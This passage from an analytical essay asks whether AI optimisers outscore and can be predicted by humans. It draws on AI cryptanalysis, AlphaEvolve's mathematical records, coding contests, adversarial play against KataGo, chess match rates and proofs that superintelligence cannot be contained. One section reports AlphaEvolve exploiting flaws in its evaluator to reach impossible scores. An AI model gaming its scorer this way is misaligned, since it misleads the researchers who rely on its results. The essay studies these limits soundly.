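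The person's advantage therefore lasts only as long as the function is hard to reverse, and AI systems have begun to test whether such functions are. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks developed by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which show that a message comes from its sender. The owner of a HAWK key publishes one part and keeps the other secret, and an attacker succeeds by recovering the secret part. HAWK was a candidate for standardisation by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two rounds of expert review. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 and with occasional guidance from a researcher. The attack cut the estimated work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

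HAWK-256 is a small version meant for testing. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work needed to attack the larger versions fell from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024, so attacking them remains impractical. This was still enough to end HAWK's candidacy, which happened on 29 July, the day after the announcement, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says people can still use HAWK securely, but only in a form too inefficient to compete.

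Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attempts had come very close to this attack, and Leiden University reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. In Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observed that the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, without fundamentally new mathematics. The episode is therefore better evidence that experts can overestimate a problem's difficulty than that AI can solve problems humans can't.

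The second attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate how strong the full cipher is. Anthropic estimates that the model made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, which Green calls a modest improvement on work from 2013. The model did not break the full cipher. The seven-round attack would take 2^89 operations, and the attacker would first need 2^105 encryptions of chosen messages, so nobody can run it to confirm the gain. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month checking the method on paper, whereas anyone can check the HAWK attack by seeing whether it recovers a key.

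The AES work also shows that a capable system can fail because it stops searching. In early runs, the model stopped after reporting that there was nothing to find. It made progress only after a researcher told it several times to look for new ideas and not to switch to an easier target.

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, considers the failure to find a stronger attack on AES perhaps more significant than the attack itself (*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, 2026). He calls the HAWK result a meaningful break but predicts that large language models will not break any established scheme. The main reason is the difference in structure between public-key schemes and symmetric ones. Public-key schemes such as HAWK usually rest on a neat mathematical problem, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Designers of ciphers and hash functions try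 to remove every pattern that would make the calculation simpler to describe. BLAKE3 is essentially a long series of elementary operations that interfere with one another, and SHA-256 is the same kind of function. Green agrees that more intelligence probably won't untangle such designs soon, but thinks AI could make real progress against public-key schemes.

Aumasson also argues that these designs have withstood thousands of hours of expert attack, but this is weaker evidence that they would withstand a system better than the experts. Anthropic's preliminary results on LEA, a cipher for small devices, give some reason for caution. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds takes about 2^86 operations, while the model's attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected, and LEA has had far less scrutiny than AES. The person who sets the hash contest can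 still outscore the optimiser, but Aumasson's prediction about all language models goes further than the evidence.

A wider test found people ahead on some schemes and AI ahead on others. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 49 schemes that people had already broken in practice. Claude Mythos 5 broke the most, 42, and the least successful model broke 32, so every model fell short of the published human result on at least seven. The models that failed had usually identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before producing a working attack. The human attacks had sometimes taken experts years, so larger budgets might close some of the gap. The models also broke between 6 and 12 at full strength of the 142 schemes for which the researchers knew of no practical attack. Two models independently found a way to recover the full key of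 the encryption scheme SpoC, which as far as the researchers know nobody had reported before.

### The matching claim with its conditions

These exceptions suggest a narrower version of the claim. Choose a class of functions, a group of people, and a budget of time and computation for the system. For a function f in that class, the system will very probably output a string t with f(t) ≥ f(s) for every string s that the group would propose, provided that:

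1. The scoring rule and the allowed strings are settled in advance and are the same for both sides.
2. The system can compute the scores that matter, or can estimate them accurately enough to choose well.
3. Nobody in the group has useful information about f that the system lacks, and nobody built f around a string they had already chosen.
4. The group cannot make so many guesses that one of them is likely to win by luck.
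5. The system is trying to maximise f, and its search can find strings at least as good as those that people would find through skill.

If the scores depend on chance or on facts that neither side knows, the claim that a superhuman optimiser beats humans usually holds only for average scores, and only against a person chosen before anyone sees the results.

The fifth condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Unless the problem is small enough for the system to check every string, evidence that the condition holds has to come from the results of this system, or similar ones, against skilled people on similar functions with a comparable budget.

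## How have AI systems fared against people on fixed functions so far?

Open problems in mathematics allow some of the cleanest tests of the matching claim. A calculation scores each proposed object, and anyone can compare that score with the best one people have published. Many of these tests involve AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, describe its successes and failures on 67 problems.

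### How AlphaEvolve searches

A simple way to maximise a function is to start with any string, make small changes and keep the ones that raise the score. AlphaEvolve does this with computer programs that produce the objects, instead of with the objects themselves. The user describes the problem in ordinary language, supplies a simple starting program and usually writes the evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

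1. It picks some of the best-scoring programs so far.
2. A large language model reads them, along with any advice from the user, and writes modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and calculates its score.
4. The highest-scoring programs become the basis for the next round.

When the researchers only wanted a good object, each program was itself a search method. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and was scored on the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. This makes C, the set of candidates in the inclusion argument, very large. But the language model still has to write a method that can find objects as good as the best human ones.

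FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, found large "cap sets", or sets of points with no three in a line. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists these among the first results that language models produced on open problems. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a language model and could change only 10 to 20 lines of code, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples and can change hundreds of lines. On one easy problem, a cheap language model beat the published record for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive model. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

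### Mathematical records

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of the more than fifty problems in Google DeepMind's announcement, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short on the remaining 5% or so. Georgiev and colleagues report that, on a longer list of problems, the system matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Mathematicians have proved that some of the matched results are optimal.

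Four of the improvements concern functions that are easy to describe:

- The kissing number is how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12.
- A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Its score is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} gives every difference from 1 to 6, so it scores 16/6, or about 2.67.
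- In the peak problem, you choose a probability distribution on an interval of length ½, draw two numbers from it independently and add them. The score is the highest point of the sum's probability density, and lower is better. A uniform distribution scores 2.
- The flatness problem also concerns the sum of two draws, from any distribution. If g is the density of the sum, the score is the integral of g² divided by the maximum of g. A perfectly flat density would score 1, while two draws from a uniform distribution score ⅔.

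| Function | Record before | AlphaEvolve's result | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 868 |
| Difference basis (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.434 |
| Peak (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.28 |
| Flatness (higher is better) | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 1 |

No object can pass the limit in the last column, but the true optimum may be well short of it. These results show that the system beat every earlier published score on the problem, but not how much more the score could be improved.

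The kissing number record rose only from 592 to 593. The record of 592 was itself recent, and 593 was still the best known value in November 2025.

A quick experiment with AlphaEvolve raised the flatness record from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which adjust all the numbers describing a distribution in the direction that most improves the score. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. Within a few hours it also found that gradient-based methods worked well, and several hours later it reached 0.961 with a distribution made of 50,000 steps. The first result was therefore well below what the system could reach, and the researchers might not have continued the run if Boyer and Li had not beaten it.

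AlphaEvolve kept its lead on the peak problem. Mathematicians once conjectured that π/2, about 1.571, was optimal, but later numerical searches lowered the record to 1.50992. After AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032, the mathematician Damek Davis tried a range of optimisation methods and could not improve on it.

People overtook AlphaEvolve on the sum-difference problem, which was part of the original announcement. The aim is to find a finite set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 1.14465 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Within weeks, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.17305, and Fan Zheng then improved it very slightly. Gerbicz's set has more than 10^43546 elements. No computer could list them all, so a search that writes out every number in its candidates could never have reached this set, but Gerbicz could define it exactly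 and work out its score. The matching claim failed here because people were using a wider set of strings than the system.

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but had been missed because the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too long to find. They doubt it is the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight. It also does better when the score changes smoothly, so that each small improvement shows where to look next. In the hash contest, by contrast, near misses score nothing, so they can't guide the search.

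Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Reaching these scores evidently doesn't require Google DeepMind's own software. But the system fell short on the other four benchmarks, so results still vary between systems that use the same general method.

### Help from the researchers

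The matching claim is about strings the system has not seen, so it matters how much the researchers told AlphaEvolve. Without advice, AlphaEvolve could not beat the old difference-basis record. It reached 2.6390 only after the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, an established construction. On the peak problem, they told it about a search method from earlier literature.

Even telling the system what score was possible could help. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. In a Nikodym set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians knew how to leave out about q^1.5 points for certain values of q. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only on the order of q log q points, far fewer when q is large. The researchers then told it that q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how.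 It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and it eventually matched the known result.

AlphaEvolve did well without hints on another problem, arranging n thin triangles so that together they cover as little area as possible. Within one or two hours, it beat a published construction by Keich for particular values of n. But when the researchers asked for a single readable program that worked for every n, its proposals did worse than Keich's construction for large n until the researchers suggested that construction as a starting point.

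In three-dimensional versions of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising but complicated construction. The researchers simplified it by hand and found a better one, which also beat the previous record. They report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when its user was an expert in the problem, and that the best results generally came from combining human expertise with its computation. This is good evidence that experts using AlphaEvolve can outdo earlier human work, but weaker evidence that AlphaEvolve could do so alone.

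The team took up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts put significant effort over many months into discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. Setup may have been faster for the 67 problems because they came from the mathematical literature, where someone had usually already stated what to maximise. The matching claim starts with a fixed function, so it applies only after this work is done.

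### Searches that exploited the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues got impossibly high scores on the first problem they tried. The score depended on an integral, which the evaluator could only approximate numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually proposed a highly irregular one for which the approximation error raised the score.

For example, suppose an evaluator estimates a function's average height by measuring it at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function with narrow spikes at exactly those points, and almost zero everywhere else, would get a huge estimate even though its true average is tiny. The team saw similar failures when an evaluator tested whether a function was positive by checking only separate points, and when it relied on answers from a cheap language model.

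These searches succeeded on the function the evaluator computed, which was also fixed, but failed on the one the researchers intended. A human mathematician who submitted an ordinary function with a good integral would have scored lower than the searches on the evaluator's function but higher on the intended one. The researchers noticed the error because the scores were impossible, but they could have mistaken the result of a smaller error for a new record.

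On the related problems, including peak and flatness, the team closed the gap in the evaluator by letting the system propose only functions made of steps of a fixed width, for which the integrals reduce to sums. They say they would use the same approach if they returned to the first problem.

Researchers can also deliberately choose an evaluator that differs from the true score. For kissing numbers, the true score is a count of spheres, which doesn't show whether a failed arrangement was close to working. To guide the search, the researchers therefore fixed the number of spheres and had the evaluator add up how far each pair overlapped. When the total fell below about 10^-20, they could use a mathematical result to prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby, and the record depends on that proof.

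### Programming contests

Unlike published records, contests measure people and machines under the same time limit. In a heuristic contest, the string is a computer program. Everyone gets the same optimisation problem, which is too large to solve exactly in the time allowed. The organisers score each program by its results on a set of test inputs.

The Japanese company AtCoder runs the best-known series of such contests. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), the 2025 final had one problem and lasted ten hours, with at least five minutes between submissions. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a model against twelve of the world's best competitors. The model worked without human help for the full ten hours, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding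 competitions* (2025) gives the winner's score as 1,812,272,558,909 points and the model's as 1,654,675,725,406. The winner was Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, who had once worked for OpenAI, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The model therefore outscored eleven of the twelve human finalists, but not all of them.

ALE-Agent, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, improved over the same year in AtCoder's regular contests. In May 2025 it came 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. On 14 December it won a four-hour contest against 804 people. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) describes the task as planning a factory in which machines make other machines. ALE-Agent valued machines that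 had not yet started work as if they were already running, an approach the people who set the problem had not anticipated. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at a cost of about $1,300. But it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and its overall rating was equal to 66th place among active users, so it could not be relied on to win the next contest.

The July 2026 final was much less close. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately chose a problem that would suit people. According to 안's *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁*, an article for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20 × 20 grid to produce 100 target brightnesses, with at most 200 changes to the parts. A human briefly took the lead on the second day, but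 OpenAI's system finished near the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match it, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

The system could have scored near the maximum total while still being far from the optimum. AtCoder often awards points on each test by comparing an entry with the best one submitted, so the leader gets almost full marks however much room for improvement remains. Under that rule, the points would depend on the other entries, and only the underlying result on each test would be a fixed function. The contest had a safeguard against exploiting the evaluator. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) states that the final tests use different inputs from those used for the provisional ranking, so a program gains nothing in the end by fitting the earlier inputs.

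OpenAI's system also won the final's algorithm division, where contestants must find exact solutions and each answer is either right or wrong. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). No human solved problem C or E. The system needed nearly six hours and five wrong attempts to solve E, so its success on that problem was not assured. An OpenAI researcher said the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of software for using more computation during the contest, and had no internet access.

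A month later, an AI system outscored everyone at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a specialised version of the Nemotron-3-Ultra model scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. The model worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. The scores are totals over several problems, so a student may still have beaten the model on one of them.

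Even when time is equal, the amount of computation a model uses can make a large difference to its score. In tests on the 2025 olympiad's problems, a smaller model in the same study scored 291, but it scored 468 when it could repeatedly write, test and improve its solutions. The gold-medal threshold was 438.3. The contest results therefore apply to a model with a particular computing budget. They support the narrower claim that AI can match skilled people who have between a few hours and two days, on problems with a reliable automatic score, but they don't show what the same people could have done in a month.

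### Superhuman players with weak spots

Winning these contests makes a system superhuman on that kind of problem, but not necessarily efficient, as research on the game of Go has shown. The earlier reply to Christiano on Arbital's page conflated the two by saying that an AI which is not efficient in any domain "must not even be able to play superhuman chess".

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human when it has enough time to search. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues began training other programs solely to beat it. Their first attack relied on a technicality about how a game ends. A later one won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacking program at ordinary Go. The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounded the ring.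 KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it in early 2023 to win 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help during play. In the critical positions, a human could see a move that would have saved the ring, but KataGo did not play it. If a move is scored by the result of perfect play after it, the human's move scored higher than KataGo's, so the matching claim was false for those positions.

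KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by training the program on positions of this kind. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, training against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which used variations on the ring.

KataGo's average results had hidden the problem because ordinary opponents rarely create such positions. An attacker can search for the positions where the program does badly, which amounts to letting the opponent choose the function. KataGo also has to choose a move based on its own estimate. When AlphaEvolve has an exact evaluator, a bad proposal from its language model wastes only one attempt, because the evaluator gives it a low score and the system keeps the better object it already had.

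Chess engines have a similar difficulty with fortresses, positions where the weaker side has set up a barrier that the stronger side can't break. An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and then estimates who is winning, so it may report a large advantage for the side with more pieces even when a human can see that the barrier will hold and the game will be a draw. In 2017, the Penrose Institute publicised a position of this kind that engines scored as a win for Black. Engines can now use tables that give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, but they still depend on estimates when there are more.

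An engine can badly misjudge a completed fortress without choosing a worse move, because most of the stronger side's moves lead to the same draw. The error does harm earlier, if the engine has a winning position and swaps pieces to reach a fortress that it wrongly evaluates as also winning. A player who recognises the fortress could then name a better move.

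## If the function is known, why can the choice not be predicted?

A player who spots a chess engine's mistake in one position may have no idea what it will play in the next. The same was true of the people who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, even though they wrote the rules it used to choose its moves. According to Arbital, they necessarily gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a player better than themselves, but the argument for this proves less than it seems to.

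### From prediction to imitation

With Deep Blue as the example, the argument for Vinge's principle has five steps:

1. Suppose one of Deep Blue's programmers could tell which move it would play in any position, without a computer's help and within the time allowed.
2. The programmer could then enter a tournament and always play the move that Deep Blue would have played.
3. Against the same opponents, these moves would get the same results as Deep Blue.
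4. The programmer would therefore be as good at chess as Deep Blue.
5. None of the programmers was that good, so none of them could make all these predictions.

Opponents choose half the moves, so the third step requires correct predictions for every position they could bring about.

The argument is simpler for a fixed function f. Let H again be the set of strings that people could propose, and suppose the system outputs a string t that scores higher than everything in H. Then t is not in H, so nobody in the group could have named it. But the matching claim also allows the system to tie with the best human proposal, in which case t may be that proposal and someone could have predicted it.

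The argument therefore applies only when a system strictly beats people. AlphaEvolve did so with its arrangement of 593 spheres, which nobody could have predicted because nobody had found an arrangement of that many. The argument does not apply to the many problems where AlphaEvolve only matched the best known result.

### How much the argument rules out

The contradiction shows only that the programmer must be wrong about at least one position. A large gap in strength requires more mistakes, but still surprisingly few.

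Suppose a win scores 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and Deep Blue would average 0.8 against some group of grandmasters, while the programmer can't average more than 0.2, however they choose their moves. If the programmer plays the moves they predict Deep Blue would make, each game goes exactly as it would for Deep Blue until the first wrong prediction. Only games with a wrong prediction can end differently, so at least 60% of the games must contain one to produce a gap of 0.6. One mistake in each of those games could be enough, because a single blunder can lose a won position. If each game lasts 40 moves, the programmer could predict 98.5% of Deep Blue's moves and still be a far worse player.

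The principle also allows an observer to assign probabilities to moves. If Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, the observer can give each a 5% chance. According to Arbital, these probabilities are sure to be well calibrated, which means that over many such positions, moves given a 5% chance occur about 5% of the time. A chess player can do better by giving higher probabilities to moves that look strong.

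Someone who plays chess as well as Deep Blue might still fail to predict its moves, because many positions offer several equally good ones. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play leads to a draw from any of the nine opening squares, so even a perfect player cannot tell which square another perfect player will choose. The observer would have to know how the system breaks ties, because more intelligence would not remove this uncertainty.

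### Running the program by hand

A reader of Arbital's page on the principle objected that a person could, in theory, predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one minute per position, a person would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The reader accepted that this was not feasible, and the page had already limited its claim to predictions made "without machine aid".

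The objection does show that "less capable" has to be relative to time and tools. A person with the code and 68,000 years for each move could predict Deep Blue, but could also play as well as Deep Blue, so this wouldn't contradict the principle. The same is true of an amateur who runs a modern engine on a laptop. A more careful version of the principle is that anyone who can't match a system's results with the time and tools they have also can't use them to predict all its choices.

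Even an exact copy of a program may not predict the original. If the program uses random numbers, the copy needs the same ones. Engines that divide a search among several processors can choose different moves on different runs, because the processors do not always finish in the same order. And to get an optimiser's output from a copy, the observer has to run the whole search.

### How often people choose the engine's move

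Since the principle is compatible with 98.5% accuracy, only measurements can show how well people predict stronger players. The closest available figures come from researchers who count how often players choose the move that an engine ranks first. This match rate is a reasonable substitute for prediction accuracy, even though the players were trying to win rather than guess the engine's choice, because a player who thought a strong engine would prefer a different move would usually have good reason to play it.

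*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that people's moves matched the choices of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, in 33% to 41% of positions, depending on how deeply Stockfish searched. These figures are for players in general, and stronger players agree with engines more often. Match rates closely follow playing strength in *CSE702 Week 3*, University at Buffalo course notes by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who develops statistical tests for cheating at chess. A fitted curve accounts for about 99% of the variation in match rates between groups of players with different ratings, once Regan has corrected the ratings of weaker players.

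Some of these matches involve indirect help from a machine. *Game Intelligence* (2023) notes that elite players prepare with engines, so they already know many of the moves engines tend to choose. To reduce this problem, *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) left out the first eight turns of every game.

The chance of a match also depends heavily on the position. A strong player is more likely to find the best move when it is much better than the alternatives, a principle that Regan (2026) applies to cheating cases in *Chess Research and Public Interests*. If five moves are about equally good and better than all the others, Regan and Haworth expect players to choose each about 20% of the time.

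Their model turns this principle into a formula. Let δ be the difference in value between the engine's first choice and another move, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is well ahead. The model calculates

y = exp(−(δ/s)^c),

where s and c describe the player. A smaller s means that the player notices smaller differences, and c reflects how consistently the player avoids inferior moves. If there are only two legal moves, the model then finds probabilities p₀ for the better move and p₁ for the other such that p₁ = p₀^(1/y) and p₀ + p₁ = 1. The table uses s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, which are within the range that Regan and Haworth found for tournament players.

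| Difference between the two moves (δ) | Chance of playing the better one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 80% |
| 1.6 | 95% |

The model describes how people choose moves. Regan and Haworth estimated that its engine played at a rating of 2650 to 2700 at the depth they used, while world champions are rated around 2800. Agreement with a much stronger engine could be lower.

An average match rate also doesn't show where the mismatches occur. Turk and Polson (2026) point out in *Chess Signatures of Play* that two players can have the same average even if one matches the engine mainly in simple positions and the other mainly in complicated ones. In their model, an honest player makes more mistakes as positions become harder. If people are like this, they predict engines worst in the positions where a better player has the most to gain.

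### Predicting a whole sequence

Small errors add up quickly over a sequence of moves. Suppose a player has a 55% chance of predicting each of an engine's moves, independently of the others. The probability of predicting 40 moves in a row is 0.55^40, or about 4 in 100 billion.

The probability of predicting all forty moves is even lower if some moves are harder to predict than others. With a 90% chance of predicting each of twenty moves and a 20% chance for each of the other twenty, the average is still 55%, but the probability of getting all forty right falls to about 1 in 800 trillion.

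But the chances are not independent, because several moves often belong to one plan. Suppose the 40 moves consist of eight five-move plans, and a player who recognises a plan can predict all its moves. With a 55% chance of recognising each plan, the probability of predicting the whole sequence is 0.55^8, or about 0.8%. Regan and Haworth treat moves as independent to keep their model simple, but acknowledge that real players follow plans. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, which describes a later version of the model, includes a correction for this. The figure of 4 in 100 billion is therefore only an illustration, and the true probability could be far higher or lower.

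### Move 37 and lessons from AlphaZero

The best-known example of a surprising machine move comes from Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and novel. DeepMind's researchers reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000.

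One famous move does not show how often experts failed to predict AlphaGo. A weaker player can also surprise a stronger one, which Vinge's principle does not explain. AlphaGo had assigned a very low probability to Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, and it went on to lose that game, although it won the match 4–1.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether experts could learn to find the surprising moves of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with ones it rated lower, and looked for simple patterns in these numbers that separated the two. They kept a pattern, which they called a concept, only if examples of it helped another AI system learn and it seemed to be missing from human games.

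In one example, most players would move a rook to attack the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives the opponent time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to find the best moves in positions based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried more positions. The results suggest that they chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the later positions. This fits Vinge's principle, which links prediction to skill, because learning to predict AlphaZero in these positions also meant learning to play them better.

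Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. The researchers also filtered the positions for difficulty, according to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), so the grandmasters' scores do not show how well they would predict AlphaZero in an ordinary game. But the study suggests that a program becomes more predictable once people have learned from its earlier choices.

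### When the choice is easy to predict

A stronger system's choice is predictable when the observer already knows the best option and there is only one. Suppose f gives a score of 1 for the two prime factors of 8,633, smaller first, and 0 for anything else. Anyone who knows that 89 × 97 = 8,633 can predict a competent system's output, however intelligent the system is.

Draughts has been solved, so computers can play it perfectly, but people can't predict the computers' moves unless they know the perfect strategy. Even then, they can be sure of a move only when every alternative would lead to a worse result.

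Even in chess, many moves are easy to predict. Sometimes the rules allow only one move, and sometimes the alternatives are so bad that the choice is obvious, as when a player must recapture a queen or lose. Regan calls a move forced if playing the next-best one would be catastrophic. An observer can predict these moves without being able to match the engine over a whole game.

The same is true of many everyday decisions. If an intelligent delivery robot has to get through a locked door and has the key, it will probably unlock the door. This prediction is less certain than that of a forced chess move, because the robot might have an option the observer has not considered, such as a quicker route. In chess, the rules determine every option. When f is a fixed function, the only options are the allowed strings, although there may be far too many for anyone to examine.

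### Surprise without greater ability

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all its possible strategies. This can happen because the agent is more intelligent than people. It can also happen because the agent searches options that people find hard to think about, even if it is less capable overall. Arbital suggests that most stories of AI algorithms behaving surprisingly can be seen this way.

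The weak program that learned to trap KataGo surprised people, and so did the irregular functions AlphaEvolve used to exploit its evaluator. Neither surprise shows that the program was better than people at the task they cared about.

Arbital also describes a stronger form, in which people would not recognise the agent's strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. A person in the eleventh century who was shown a sketch of an air conditioner would not have known enough physics to see why it would cool a house. Whether AI could have a similar advantage today depends on how much people still don't know. Such strategies seem more plausible in human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood, than in a domain whose rules people know completely.

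If f is quick to compute, people can recognise a good string t by calculating f(t), even if they don't understand t. In the same way, the person from the eleventh century could have switched on a working air conditioner and felt the cold air. Strong uncontainability is a greater problem when people have to judge a plan before they can measure its results.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

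Some writers, including Yampolskiy (2019) in *Unpredictability of AI*, present the unpredictability of advanced AI as a mathematical theorem. Yampolskiy's proof is essentially the argument for Vinge's principle, applied to a system defined as smarter than any person. It rules out only predicting all of the system's decisions, since a person can predict its moves at tic-tac-toe without being superintelligent. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still be better than chance.

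The proof does not support Yampolskiy's further conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. We often can't predict what a calculator will display, but we can know that the answer will fit on its screen. Similarly, without knowing which output a system will choose, someone might establish that none of its possible outputs would be harmful. This does not show whether anyone can do so for a powerful AI.

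A different kind of proof comes from the theory of computation. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, consider a checker that takes any program and any input and correctly decides whether running them together would harm people. They prove that no such checker exists:

1. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then performs an action that harms people.
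2. The new program causes harm if T eventually halts, and causes none if T runs forever.
3. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program halts.
4. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

This proof does not depend on intelligence. Most of the programs it covers would be less capable than a person at almost everything. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any other program, that its inputs can be arbitrarily complex, and that it has a harmful action available. The first assumption alone would not be enough, because a program that could run any calculation but could only print the result in a sealed room might always be harmless.

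The proof also requires the checker to be right about every program. A checker could instead block any program that it could not prove harmless within an hour. It would block many harmless programs, but if its proofs and its definition of harm were correct, it would never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this approach by requiring the control system to allow every harmless program. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a useful superintelligence would be too general for these methods, but the theorem does not establish this.

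The theorem also does not apply to a program that must stop after a fixed time, because running it for that long will reveal its output. Deep Blue had to move before its clock ran out, so the proof does not rule out finding its next move by running a copy of the machine. Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to learn what some programs will do is to run them. But he notes Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some irreducible processes become predictable when an observer ignores the fine details.

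People may be able to settle individual cases of a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to illustrate how hard it is to predict even simple programs. They noted that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. The 2024 proof of the fifth busy beaver value settled all of these cases.

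## What can be predicted about a smarter agent?

Even if you can't predict exactly which move Deep Blue will make next, you can still give a sensible probability to each legal move. You could then build a second chess player, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, that chooses its move in each position at random according to those probabilities. If you think there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will move its knight, RandomBlue moves its knight 30% of the time.

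Your forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You always play the move that looks best to you, while RandomBlue plays that move only as often as you expect Deep Blue to.

### Same moves, different results

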